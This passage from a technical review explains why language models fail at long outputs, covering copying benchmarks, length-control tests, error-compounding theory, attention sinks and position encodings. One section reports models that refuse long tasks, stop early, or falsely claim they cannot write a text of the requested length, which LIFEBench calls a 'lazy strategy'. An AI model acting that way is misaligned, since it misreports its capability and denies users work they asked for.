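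All five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus) failed on a substantial share of the strings and lists. Their accuracy fell as the texts got longer, often to well below 50 percent, although every text was a small fraction of what the models could read at once. The servers returned a valid response to every prompt, so technical faults did not contribute to the failures.

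A further test by Wen and colleagues, which kept the length constant, gives the most direct evidence that repetition was responsible. They repeated a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters until the text was 1,000 letters long, then switched each letter at random with a fixed probability. With ten-letter blocks, about 82 percent of the blocks survive intact when the chance of a switch is 2 percent, and 35 percent survive when it is 10 percent. The three models tested, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus, copied more accurately when there were more switches, even though the switches made the text less predictable.

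This is probably because models copy partly by prefix matching, in which they find where the last few tokens occurred before and write what came next. A switched letter helps the model identify its place, whereas many places in an unbroken pattern match equally well. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, link the unusually high weight that models give to the first token with the unrelated text they write when asked to repeat a single word.

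Training a model specifically to copy only partly solves the problem. Qwen3-8B still made errors after Wen and colleagues trained it further on strings of two symbols. After such training, their own smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters and standard position encoding, copied 99.6 percent of the 1,000-token strings made mostly of one letter. It copied 26.8 percent at 2,000 tokens and none at 4,000. Its training had included nothing longer than about 1,000 tokens, so it had not learned a copying procedure that works at any length.

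Guo and colleagues found that repetition makes copying less accurate even at lengths the models saw in training. They trained small models only on copying, using strings of up to 2,000 letters that included plenty of repetition. Close to that limit, models with the usual method of encoding position copied 97 percent of random strings, 81 percent of partly repeated ones and 26 percent of identical ones. The last figure varied widely among three training runs. During the test, the researchers supplied the correct preceding text at every step, so early errors could not have caused later ones.

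### Transcribing numbers and contracts

Programmers often need a list of constants copied into code, a much more common need than copying 300 b's. A program with one constant missing may still run without an error message, and a reviewer is unlikely to check hundreds of long numbers by eye.

Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, tested copying with lists of 100, 300 and 500 numbers. The example numbers in the prompts have 28 digits each, 20 after the decimal point. The researchers asked 11 open models to write Python code that assigned every number to its own variable, and they worded the request in two ways. They ran each model 100 times for each combination of list length and wording.

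When the list had 100 numbers, 41 percent of the runs included every number. At 300 and 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs did. The average share of numbers that appeared in the code fell from 63 percent to 16 percent and then 7 percent. The table gives the results for the five models that did best on the 100-number list.

| Model | Share copied, list of 100 | List of 300 | List of 500 | Runs with none of the 500 |
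|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 73.9% | 35.9% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.9% | 52.9% | 25.9% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 23.2% | 1.5% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.7% | 11.3% | 1.0% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.4% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 80.0% |

Success on the short list therefore poorly predicted success on the long one. All five models looked nearly equal at 100 numbers, but at 500 the best copied about 70 times as much as the worst.

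The averages also combine runs that copied a large part of the list with runs that contained none of its numbers. Runs with no correct numbers made up 45 percent of the total when the list had 300 numbers and 57 percent when it had 500. With the 300-number list, gpt-oss-20b included at least 214 of the numbers in half of its runs and none in a quarter.

Haque and colleagues did not examine the raw outputs, so they could not establish what happened in those empty runs. A refusal, a cut-off or a change of format would each produce the same score. Even the best run on the longest list contained only 271 of the 500 numbers, which made the researchers suspect an output limit. Their scoring looked for each number as an exact string anywhere in the code, so it counted rounded numbers as missing but did not penalise numbers that were out of order or repeated. The study shows that these models could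 not do the job as the researchers ran them, but not how much of the failure came from the models and how much from the settings.

The boundary depends on the kind of number and the model. *SepSeq* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used shorter numbers, with three decimal places, and compared the standard and reasoning versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each version copied 50 lists in each of five length ranges, at temperature 0.

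| Numbers in the list | Standard version, exact copies | Reasoning version, exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 100% | 100% |
| 33 to 128 | 100% | 72% |
| 129 to 256 | 100% | 32% |
| 257 to 512 | 14% | 0% |
| 513 to 1,024 | 0% | 0% |

The standard version made no errors on 150 lists of up to 256 numbers but failed on almost every longer one. A small, constant chance of error per number does not easily explain such an abrupt change, because it would have caused errors in some of the shorter lists too.

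Models also make mistakes when copying ordinary prose. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) measured how often models exactly reproduced passages from contracts. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded 56 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 42 percent and GPT-4.1 nano 33 percent. The last two are small, cheap models, but Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro could copy random letters almost perfectly. Contracts contain a lot of stock wording, which gives prefix matching many chances to pick the wrong clause. A decoding method built for copying raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 16 to 35 percent, and combining the method with further training raised it to 96 percent.

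### Whether reasoning helps a model copy

In the direct comparison by Sun and colleagues, the standard version of Qwen3 copied 63 percent of all the lists correctly, while the reasoning version copied only 41 percent. The researchers suggest that machinery meant for complex thought acts as noise in a mechanical task, but they did not test that explanation. They also counted one extra space anywhere in the output as a failure, so formatting errors could account for some of the difference.

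One pair of models is limited evidence, and most of the other results come from models that hardly reasoned. Wen and colleagues disabled reasoning in DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus and set it to low in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guo and colleagues disabled it in Qwen3.5, which produced the overrun of almost 80,000 characters. These failures are therefore evidence about direct copying, and a model that has time to divide a string into numbered pieces might do better.

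None of these tests let the model use a program to do the copying, which would be the obvious method in practice. Haque and colleagues recommend keeping the data in a separate file and having the model write code that loads it. Sun and colleagues object that tools don't remove the difficulty, because a model that passes numbers to a program must first copy them correctly into the request. This objection applies to numbers pasted into a chat but not to data in a file, because then the model has to copy only the file's name.

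### Asking for a given number of words

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 26 models could write to a requested length. Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, included open questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task had ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese). Separate prompts asked for exactly, at most and at least each length, making 10,800 prompts in total.

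The score depends on the deviation *d*, which is the output length minus the target, divided by the target. For an exact target, the score is 100 × *e*^(5*d*) if the text is too short and 100 × *e*^(−2*d*) if it is too long. If a user asks for 1,000 words, a text of 800 words has a deviation of −0.2 and scores 37, while a text of 1,200 words scores 67. Zhang and colleagues penalised short texts more heavily because a user can delete surplus words but has to write missing ones. Other tests measure the miss in words. *LARFT* (2026) describes one such test, Lenctrl-Bench, whose targets are mostly under 500 words. An average miss in words would be misleading across LIFEBench's range of targets, because a 50-word miss matters little in a text of 8,000 words but a great deal in one of 16.

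OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest on exact targets, at 75.4, and missed the requested length by 13 percent on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0. The other 23 models scored below 60. Most models followed short targets reasonably well but did much worse beyond some length. Almost none reached its maker's advertised maximum output length, and tests with targets of up to 32,000 words confirmed this.

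The scores for "at most" were far higher, with 19 models above 90, compared with only six for "at least". One would expect this difference if models usually write too little, because a 900-word text satisfies a request for at most 8,192 words.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps, because a model can plan and adjust the length as it reasons. The top three models all reason. But the benchmark also includes five models that ran both with and without reasoning, and the benefit is less clear in those comparisons.

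| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 44.0 |

The average gain is less than two points. The success of o3-mini may come as much from how OpenAI trained it as from its reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini, which also reasons, scored only 48.3.

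Models struggle partly because they are poor at judging how many words they have already written. Scores were lowest for summaries, where the models also had to read a source of 10,000 to 15,000 words, and longer inputs generally lowered scores.

Training a model to write long texts evidently doesn't teach it to write to an exact length. The three models in the benchmark with such training did worse on exact targets than most of the others. One of them, Suri-I-ORPO, missed the target length by 506 percent on average. A text can't be more than 100 percent too short, so the model must often have written several times the requested length.

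### How models fall short

*LIFEBench* records several ways of missing a long target. Some models stop early, some refuse, and others output a claim that they cannot write a text of that length when they could have written far more than they did. Zhang and colleagues call the last of these a lazy strategy and distinguish it from a real lack of ability.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, examined abbreviation more closely. Their benchmark consists of requests for texts of up to 500 chapters and 100,000 words, each repeated five times to measure how much the length varies. One task was a story in 100 sections, with a target of about 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, in seven sections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176 words in two sections.

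Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also extremely consistent, with a standard deviation of about three words. Low variation is therefore not a sign of success. He et al. found the same thing with an older benchmark, on which one model seemed stable at a target of 16,000 because it produced roughly 900 words every time. LongWriter-8B, a model specially trained for long texts, was at the other extreme. At its worst, the standard deviation of its output length slightly exceeded the average, so a user could not predict whether a request would produce a short or very long text.

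A heavily abbreviated output can still get a high quality score. A judge model gave the two stories 87 and 89 percent, although they contained only 7 and 2 of the 100 sections, so it evidently rated just the writing that was there. In the comparable coding task, missing functions lowered the score, because a program ran each function and counted the correct ones as a share of the 100 requested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3 percent. GPT-4o mini got 85 percent, so it could continue through a long list of similar items even though it stopped early on the story. Across the benchmark, models wrote longer and steadier outputs when the task had a fixed structure.

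He and colleagues also tried a decoding method that lowers the probability of tokens associated with known failures. It increased the average length of one model's outputs by 148 percent and reduced the variation by 69 percent, without retraining.

Padding is harder to detect. Both benchmarks can show that a text is too long, but a word count does not distinguish a new scene from a repeated paragraph. A story that reached 8,192 words by repeating its last page would get full marks for length in *LIFEBench*. Anyone using a length score as evidence of good long writing therefore also needs to check for repetition.

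All the models in these two length benchmarks are old by the standards of late 2026, so their very short stories are probably weak evidence about current models. The copying tests are more recent, but even the newest models they cover, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) made models keep writing to a fixed length, 16,000 tokens of fiction in one test, so that they could not avoid the difficulty by stopping early. Six newer models, including the open models Gemma 4 31B and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, looped less at temperature 1 than the ten models in the main experiment.

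At temperature 2, the result depended on how the decoding rule limited the choice of tokens. Top-p, a common rule, samples from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Top-nσ keeps only tokens whose scores are close to the highest one. In a separate test, nine models wrote texts with no set length, and a judge rated each stretch of the writing. The rating with top-nσ started at 5.7 and stayed above 4.5 to the end, but with top-p it was 1.0 in every stretch, so those texts were broken from the start.

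## Theory: compounding errors, lost position and the failure to stop

In the copying tests, accuracy fell as the texts grew longer, even though the last token is no harder to write than the first. The simplest explanation is that a longer output gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

### The compounding argument

Suppose a model has the same chance of an error, *e*, at every token, and that errors at different tokens are independent. The chance that all *n* tokens are right is then (1 − *e*)^*n*.

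| Errors per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |

To have an even chance of filling a 128,000-token output limit without an error, a model must average no more than one error in about 185,000 tokens.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to slides that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, prepared for a debate at New York University in March 2023. One slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". LeCun stated his formula "assuming independence of errors" (quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). He acknowledged in a 2024 interview that this was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive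 Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

Because of teacher forcing, a model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) credit a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and others with formally stating the problem. That same year, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and others proposed to remedy it by training language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

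Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula is also encouraging, because a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. If *p* is the chance of getting one step right, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is 69 steps when *p* is 99 percent and 693 when it is 99.9 percent. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show in a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

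Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions in the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and errors can't be repaired. The algebra is correct if all three hold. If any of them fails, a long output can be safer or riskier than the formula predicts.

### Harmless errors and repaired errors

Most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict, and an error in many of them is harmless. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore divide tokens into two groups. Key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, depend on distant context or general knowledge. Grammar and the nearby words largely determine the others. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is roughly (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)^*k* × (1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)^(*n*−*k*), where *e*<sub>key</sub> and *e*<sub>non</sub> are the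 error rates for key and other tokens, and *e*<sub>non</sub> is close to zero.

How much this helps depends on how the number of key tokens grows with the text's length. The table assumes a 1 percent error rate on key tokens and no errors on the rest.

| Length in tokens | Key tokens are 9% of the text | Key tokens grow with the square root of length | Key tokens stay at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
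| 10,000 | 0.01% | 37% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 4% | 61% |

Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. Their main measurement comes from earlier work by Fang and others, who found that about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. This does not show that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If the share is the same at every length, the chance of success still falls exponentially, only more slowly than if every token were equally risky. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's results and have not fitted it to data.

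A model can also correct an error. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant pointed to models that reach a wrong answer while working through a problem in writing, then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer rises and then falls, which cannot happen under the formula.

Another participant argued a different version: if a model's probabilities differ even slightly from those of human writing, a long text from the model becomes exponentially less likely as a piece of human writing. The model then has to continue from contexts increasingly unlike its training data. The reply was that an unlikely text can still make sense, since the model doesn't need to reproduce an existing document.

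Participants in the discussion also suggested, plausibly, that a model can better recover from an error when its training data contains examples of similar recoveries. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to carry on after one. Scientific papers rarely include the mistakes their authors made along the way, so a model gets little practice from them at recovering from a mistake in reasoning.

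Some formal versions of the argument assume that later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) does this by assuming that extending two texts never brings them closer together. This is reasonable for a copying test, where one wrong letter spoils the copy, but not for a reasoning trace, which can contain a dozen abandoned attempts and still end in the right answer.

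Miranda proposes testing the formula against a model with two states, on track and off track, in which an output that goes off track can return. If an output goes off track with a probability of 0.001 at each token and returns with a probability of 0.05, it has a 98 percent chance of being on track at both token 1,000 and token 100,000. Miranda's post describes the test but has no results yet. It mainly concerns systems with a verifier, a program that rejects wrong steps so that the model can try again. Recovery is probably harder for a model writing without one.

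### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues measured how a model's own mistakes affect its later work. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt contained everything the task required, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

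Compounding alone would produce such a decline, but accuracy on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as an error.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and controlled what share were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Since the length was the same, the wrong answers caused this further drop, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

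Larger models performed better over long histories, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but even these got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. This is probably because a model trained to predict the next token continues the patterns in its context, including a series of wrong sums. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had suggested much the same after finding that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when given the correct earlier digits.

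Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern, or each turn may have started afresh because the system removed earlier reasoning traces from the context. In models without reasoning, cutting earlier turns out of the context also reduced self-conditioning, but prompting them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Models that write one token at a time can therefore avoid self-conditioning. The experiment tested the effect across whole turns of a conversation, and its size within a single stretch of prose could be quite different.

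*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how errors make later errors more likely. If the error rate is *q* at the first step and *c* measures how strongly earlier errors raise it, the rate at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t*−1). With *q* at 0.1 percent and *c* at 0.01, the rate is 0.27 percent at step 100 and 2 percent at step 300. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not estimate *q* or *c* from data.

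### Small errors that cross a threshold

In the transcription tests, the standard version of Qwen3 failed abruptly once the lists passed a certain length. A constant error rate does not easily explain this pattern, and self-conditioning can begin only after a first mistake. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers an explanation of why accuracy can stay high and then fall steeply.

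Their explanation starts with attention. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that uses attention to gather information from earlier tokens. At each step, attention gives every available token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the tokens' information. To add two long numbers, for example, the model needs to put all the weight on one digit from each number and a carry, but in practice a little weight goes to irrelevant digits.

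1. Each irrelevant token shifts the result slightly.
2. The shifts accumulate over the context. If they were independent, they would partly cancel, and 100 of them would typically add up to about 10 times a single shift. Digits come from a small set, however, and the network processes them all in the same way, so the shifts can push in the same direction and add up to as much as 100 times a single shift.
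3. The network picks the token whose representation is closest to the result. As long as the total shift is small, this is still the right token. The error then disappears, because only the chosen token goes into the context.
4. Once the total shift crosses a threshold, a wrong token is closer, and the model writes that one.

The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, *r* for the noise per token and *q* for the number of directions in which the result can plausibly go wrong. For a task of length *c*, the predicted accuracy is γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2), where γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. When *q* is 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). The table shows this case for *r* = 0.0001, next to a compounding curve that has the same accuracy at length 100.

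| Length of task | Threshold formula | Compounding formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 87% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including reversing lists, multiplying and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used about 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted nearly all the results well, while the compounding formula did not. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained an explicit rule for every move, but accuracy still collapsed at long lengths. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that the models could not work out a method.

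The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they made it use a single digit-by-digit procedure, its results fit the formula.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the details of the mechanism. A version that treats the shifts as independent fitted about as well, and Raju and Netrapalli rejected it mainly because its values of *q* were harder to interpret. They also studied only tasks that use a small set of tokens repeatedly, so the curve may not apply to an essay. One result supports their view that attention goes to the wrong tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to label each digit with its place in the number, multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

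### Copying by prefix matching

Copying should suit attention, because only one earlier token matters at each step, but finding that token is difficult. Wen and colleagues describe two ways to find it. A model can keep track of position, so that after 40 tokens it retrieves the 41st, or it can use prefix matching, which looks for the most recently copied tokens in the source and retrieves the token that follows them. If the source text is "red kite red barn tall gate" and the copy so far is "red kite red", matching only the last word leaves both "kite" and "barn" as possible next words.

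1. The model takes the last few tokens of the copy, here "kite red".
2. It finds the place in the source where those tokens occur.
3. It retrieves the token that comes next there, "barn".
4. It writes "barn", and the process starts again with "red barn".

If the model matched only the last word, "red", it would find two places and might write "kite" again, so the match must be longer than any phrase that occurs twice. Researchers use the term "induction heads" for the parts of a network that do this kind of matching. According to Guo and colleagues, Jelassi and others proved in 2024 that a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long texts this way if no sequence of a certain length occurs more than once.

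Repeated text does not meet that condition. In a run of 300 b's, any short stretch matches hundreds of places. Nearly all of them are followed by another b, so the model gets the right letter every time but no information about when to stop. In a repeating pattern with occasional irregularities, matching the wrong place also produces wrong letters, because the model can jump to another repeat and skip or duplicate the text in between.

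A model could avoid both problems by keeping track of its position, but this is difficult. When a model copies *n* tokens, each source token lies *n* tokens back, plus a few for the separator, so the distance is about 5 tokens for a 5-letter string and 500 for a 500-letter one. A position encoding, which is how a transformer represents the order of its tokens, usually makes it easy to attend to a token a fixed distance back, but not to one whose distance changes with the length of the input.

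Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distances between tokens cannot copy every string of up to five symbols, even when there are only two kinds of symbol. A two-layer transformer with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most leading models use, can copy strings with suitable parameters, up to a length that depends on how large those parameters may be. Standard models are therefore capable of copying by position, but training does not reliably lead them to do it.

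Wen and colleagues trained small models on random strings of up to 100 symbols. The models copied new random strings perfectly but did poorly on strings made mostly of one symbol, as one would expect from prefix matching. The researchers also trained a small model on such repetitive strings and examined its attention weights during a failed copy. In the first layer, some weight went to the markers around the source, which could help establish position, and some went to tokens a fixed distance back, which is typical of matching. The last layer put weight on the right source token but also, at regular intervals, on wrong tokens nearby. The model seems to have used both position and matching. The use of position is tied to the lengths in training, and matching fails on repetition, which would explain why copying got worse with both length and repetition.

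### Why a model may be unable to stop

Guo and colleagues proved that certain transformers cannot both copy a long run of identical tokens correctly and stop at the end. The proof depends on rounding, which occurs because computers store numbers with limited precision. The theorem assumes that attention adds its terms one at a time from left to right, rounding after each addition.

1. A rounded sum eventually stops growing. A calculator that keeps two significant digits can count 98, 99, 100, but then it stays at 100, because 101 rounds to 100. If each number has *p* bits, adding the same amount again and again stops changing the sum after at most 2^*p* steps.
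2. Attention divides one such sum by another. On a long run of b's both sums stall, so beyond a certain point the first layer returns exactly the same result for every further b.
3. The second layer then receives a run of identical inputs, and its own sums stall. The same thing happens in each later layer.
4. After the last layer, one more b leaves the scores for the next token exactly as they were.

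Suppose such a model has to copy a run of *L* b's that is long enough to pass this threshold. To write the last b, it must predict "b" after writing *L* − 1 of them. The scores are the same after it has written all *L*, so under greedy decoding it predicts "b" again and continues until it reaches its length limit. If the end token scored highest at that point instead, it would also have scored highest one step earlier, and the model would have stopped too soon. So the model either makes a mistake before it finishes the run or never stops.

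The threshold is the sum, over all the layers, of 2^*p* and the distance at which the layer's position signal becomes constant. The theorem applies when this threshold grows more slowly than the maximum length the model is designed to copy. Adding width, meaning more numbers to represent each token, does not help. The theorem covers transformers whose only position signal is an adjustment to attention that stops changing beyond some distance:

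- **No position encoding.** The model gets information about order only because each token can attend to itself and earlier tokens but not later ones.
- **ALiBi, in one implementation.** This encoding lowers the weight of distant tokens by a penalty that grows with distance. The theorem applies if the program computes the penalty by repeated rounded addition, because the penalty then stalls too.
- **Hard-ALiBi with a bounded window.** Some parts of the attention can see only a limited number of recent tokens, and the rest have no position encoding.

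The theorem does not cover RoPE, so it proves nothing about most leading models. Guo and colleagues say only that those models' failures resemble the ones it predicts. The theorem's guaranteed threshold is also much longer than the run on which Qwen3.5 failed. For a six-layer model with 16-bit numbers and no position encoding, the threshold is 6 × 65,536, or about 393,000 tokens. A sum can stall long before that, but Qwen3.5 overran on 300 b's, which may be as few as 75 tokens. With exact arithmetic, the balance of attention between the run and the rest of the prompt would keep changing as the run grew, so some information about its length would survive. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to other ways of adding up the terms.

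The researchers' training experiments suggest that the difficulty extends beyond what the theorem covers. The table shows how often small models exactly copied strings of nearly 2,000 letters, the longest they saw in training. The original transformer used sinusoidal encoding, which gives each position its own pattern of wave values. The researchers propose value rotation as a remedy.

| Position encoding | Random strings | Partly repeated | All identical |
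|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi, computed directly | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Value rotation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Directly computed ALiBi, RoPE and sinusoidal encoding all lie outside the theorem, yet models with them failed on most identical strings.

### Position encodings that make copying easier

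Most position encodings change how much weight each earlier token receives. This has little effect on a run of identical tokens, because any weighted average of the same information is the same. Value rotation, which Guo and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Jianlin Su, makes the information that attention returns depend on distance. The result then differs between the 40th b in a run and the 41st, even if the attention weights are the same.

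The small model in the table measures how far each token is from the start of the source or the start of the copy. It uses four repeating cycles of lengths 5, 7, 11 and 13. Letter 2,000, for example, leaves remainders of 0, 5, 9 and 11 when divided by those numbers. No other position up to 5,005 has the same four remainders, because 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. To find the next letter to copy, the model can look for the position in the source with the right remainders, regardless of what the letters are. The end of the source has its own remainders, so the model can use the same rule to determine when to stop.

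On strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, longer than any in its training, the model's average accuracy was 98.0 percent for random strings, 99.6 percent for partly repeated ones and 99.8 percent for identical ones. At 5,008 letters, just after the remainders start to repeat, accuracy fell to 0.35 percent for random strings and 25 percent for partly repeated ones. The sudden drop is good evidence that the model had learned to use the cycles. It also means the method has a fixed limit, although more cycles would raise it. Guo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer of this kind can copy every string up to any chosen length, with modest increases in precision and width.

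In a control experiment, the researchers applied the same four cycles to the attention weights instead. On 2,000 identical letters, that model predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end token in the right place. The theorem describes this failure, although it does not cover this model. Here too, they supplied the correct preceding text at each step, so the models did not write these copies unaided.

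Wen and colleagues' remedy, 2D-RoPE, numbers tokens by row and column, with a new row after each line break. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, the 41st token of the copy is in the same column as the 41st token of the source, or a fixed number of columns away if the lines begin with different labels. The distance between columns no longer depends on the length of the text, and a single layer is enough to copy. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, a one-layer model with this encoding copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length, and a 12-layer model did so at up to 100 times.

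They also built complete language models with 2D-RoPE, ranging from 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which scored about as well on common-sense questions as models with ordinary RoPE. After further training on copying, the largest was nearly perfect on the doubling strings that the commercial models failed on. The comparison is biased towards 2D-RoPE because the commercial models had no such training, but Qwen3-8B had it and still made errors.

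The method depends on line breaks. When Wen and colleagues separated the source and the copy with an asterisk instead of a line break, most of the advantage at longer lengths disappeared. A variant that learns where rows begin kept its advantage in that test. Neither 2D-RoPE nor value rotation has been tested in a model of commercial size, and Guo and colleagues have not yet tested value rotation in ordinary language modelling.

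### How repetition can lead to unrelated text

A model that has lost its place sometimes abandons the repeated word and writes something unrelated, as some models did in Chroma's tests. Yona and colleagues attribute a similar failure in four older open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to the way a transformer treats the first token of its input.

Attention weights have to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and much of the spare weight goes to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and it seems to help models write fluently. In Llama 2, the sink forms in three steps:

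1. In the first layer, the relevant parts of the attention favour tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so all its weight falls on itself, and this marks it out from the others.
2. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to the first token's representation.
3. The large values attract attention in later layers.

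A long run of one word disrupts the first step. Almost every token the first layer can attend to is a copy of that word, and averaging identical copies gives the same result as a single copy. The instruction at the start of the prompt receives a smaller share of the attention as the run grows. The first layer therefore marks the repeated words almost as it would a first token. The same neurons respond, and many tokens attract the attention that normally goes to the first token alone.

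Yona and colleagues proved that, as a run of one repeated word grows without limit, the representation of the last word approaches that of the word on its own. Their proof covers RoPE and every other bounded position encoding that acts only on attention weights. In practice, the false sinks appeared after about 450 repetitions in the first Llama model and about 4,000 in Llama 3.

The researchers got more direct evidence by changing the neurons. Switching them off shrank the unusually large values for both the first token and the repeated words. In a separate repair, they held a neuron at its ordinary level for every token after the first, which stopped the divergence in their examples. This repair changed scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points in each of the three models they checked.

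The account is incomplete. The first-layer behaviour was specific to Llama 2, although the other models also had neurons that created sinks. Some words, such as "dust", did not produce false sinks in Llama 2 however often they occurred. The repair also does not fix the underlying weakness, because the first layer still cannot distinguish a long run of a word from a single occurrence.

Guo and colleagues' theorem, which predicts endless repetition, is compatible with Yona and colleagues' account of how models depart from it. In both, the model's internal state gradually stops reflecting how many copies came before. If that state still makes the repeated token likely, the model repeats it too many times, but if it resembles the state at the start of a new text, the model could produce almost anything. No one has yet tested whether false sinks also caused the random text that Chroma found in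 Gemini and Qwen models.

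## Experiments on repetition loops

In the copying tests, the prompt already contained repetition. Loops also occur when the prompt contains none and the model starts repeating its own text. Researchers first studied these loops in models continuing web pages and encyclopedia articles, and later in models solving competition mathematics problems.

### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that the text a model rates as most probable is often bad. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens. One decoding rule they tested, beam search, follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones, and it often produced loops. In one example, while continuing a story about unicorns in the Andes, the model named a Mexican university and then repeated the name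 over and over. Human writing contains many words that are hard to predict, so its probability varies much more from token to token than that of beam-search text.

Holtzman and colleagues also found that the vast majority of phrases they tried, including phrases made of random words, became more probable with each repetition.

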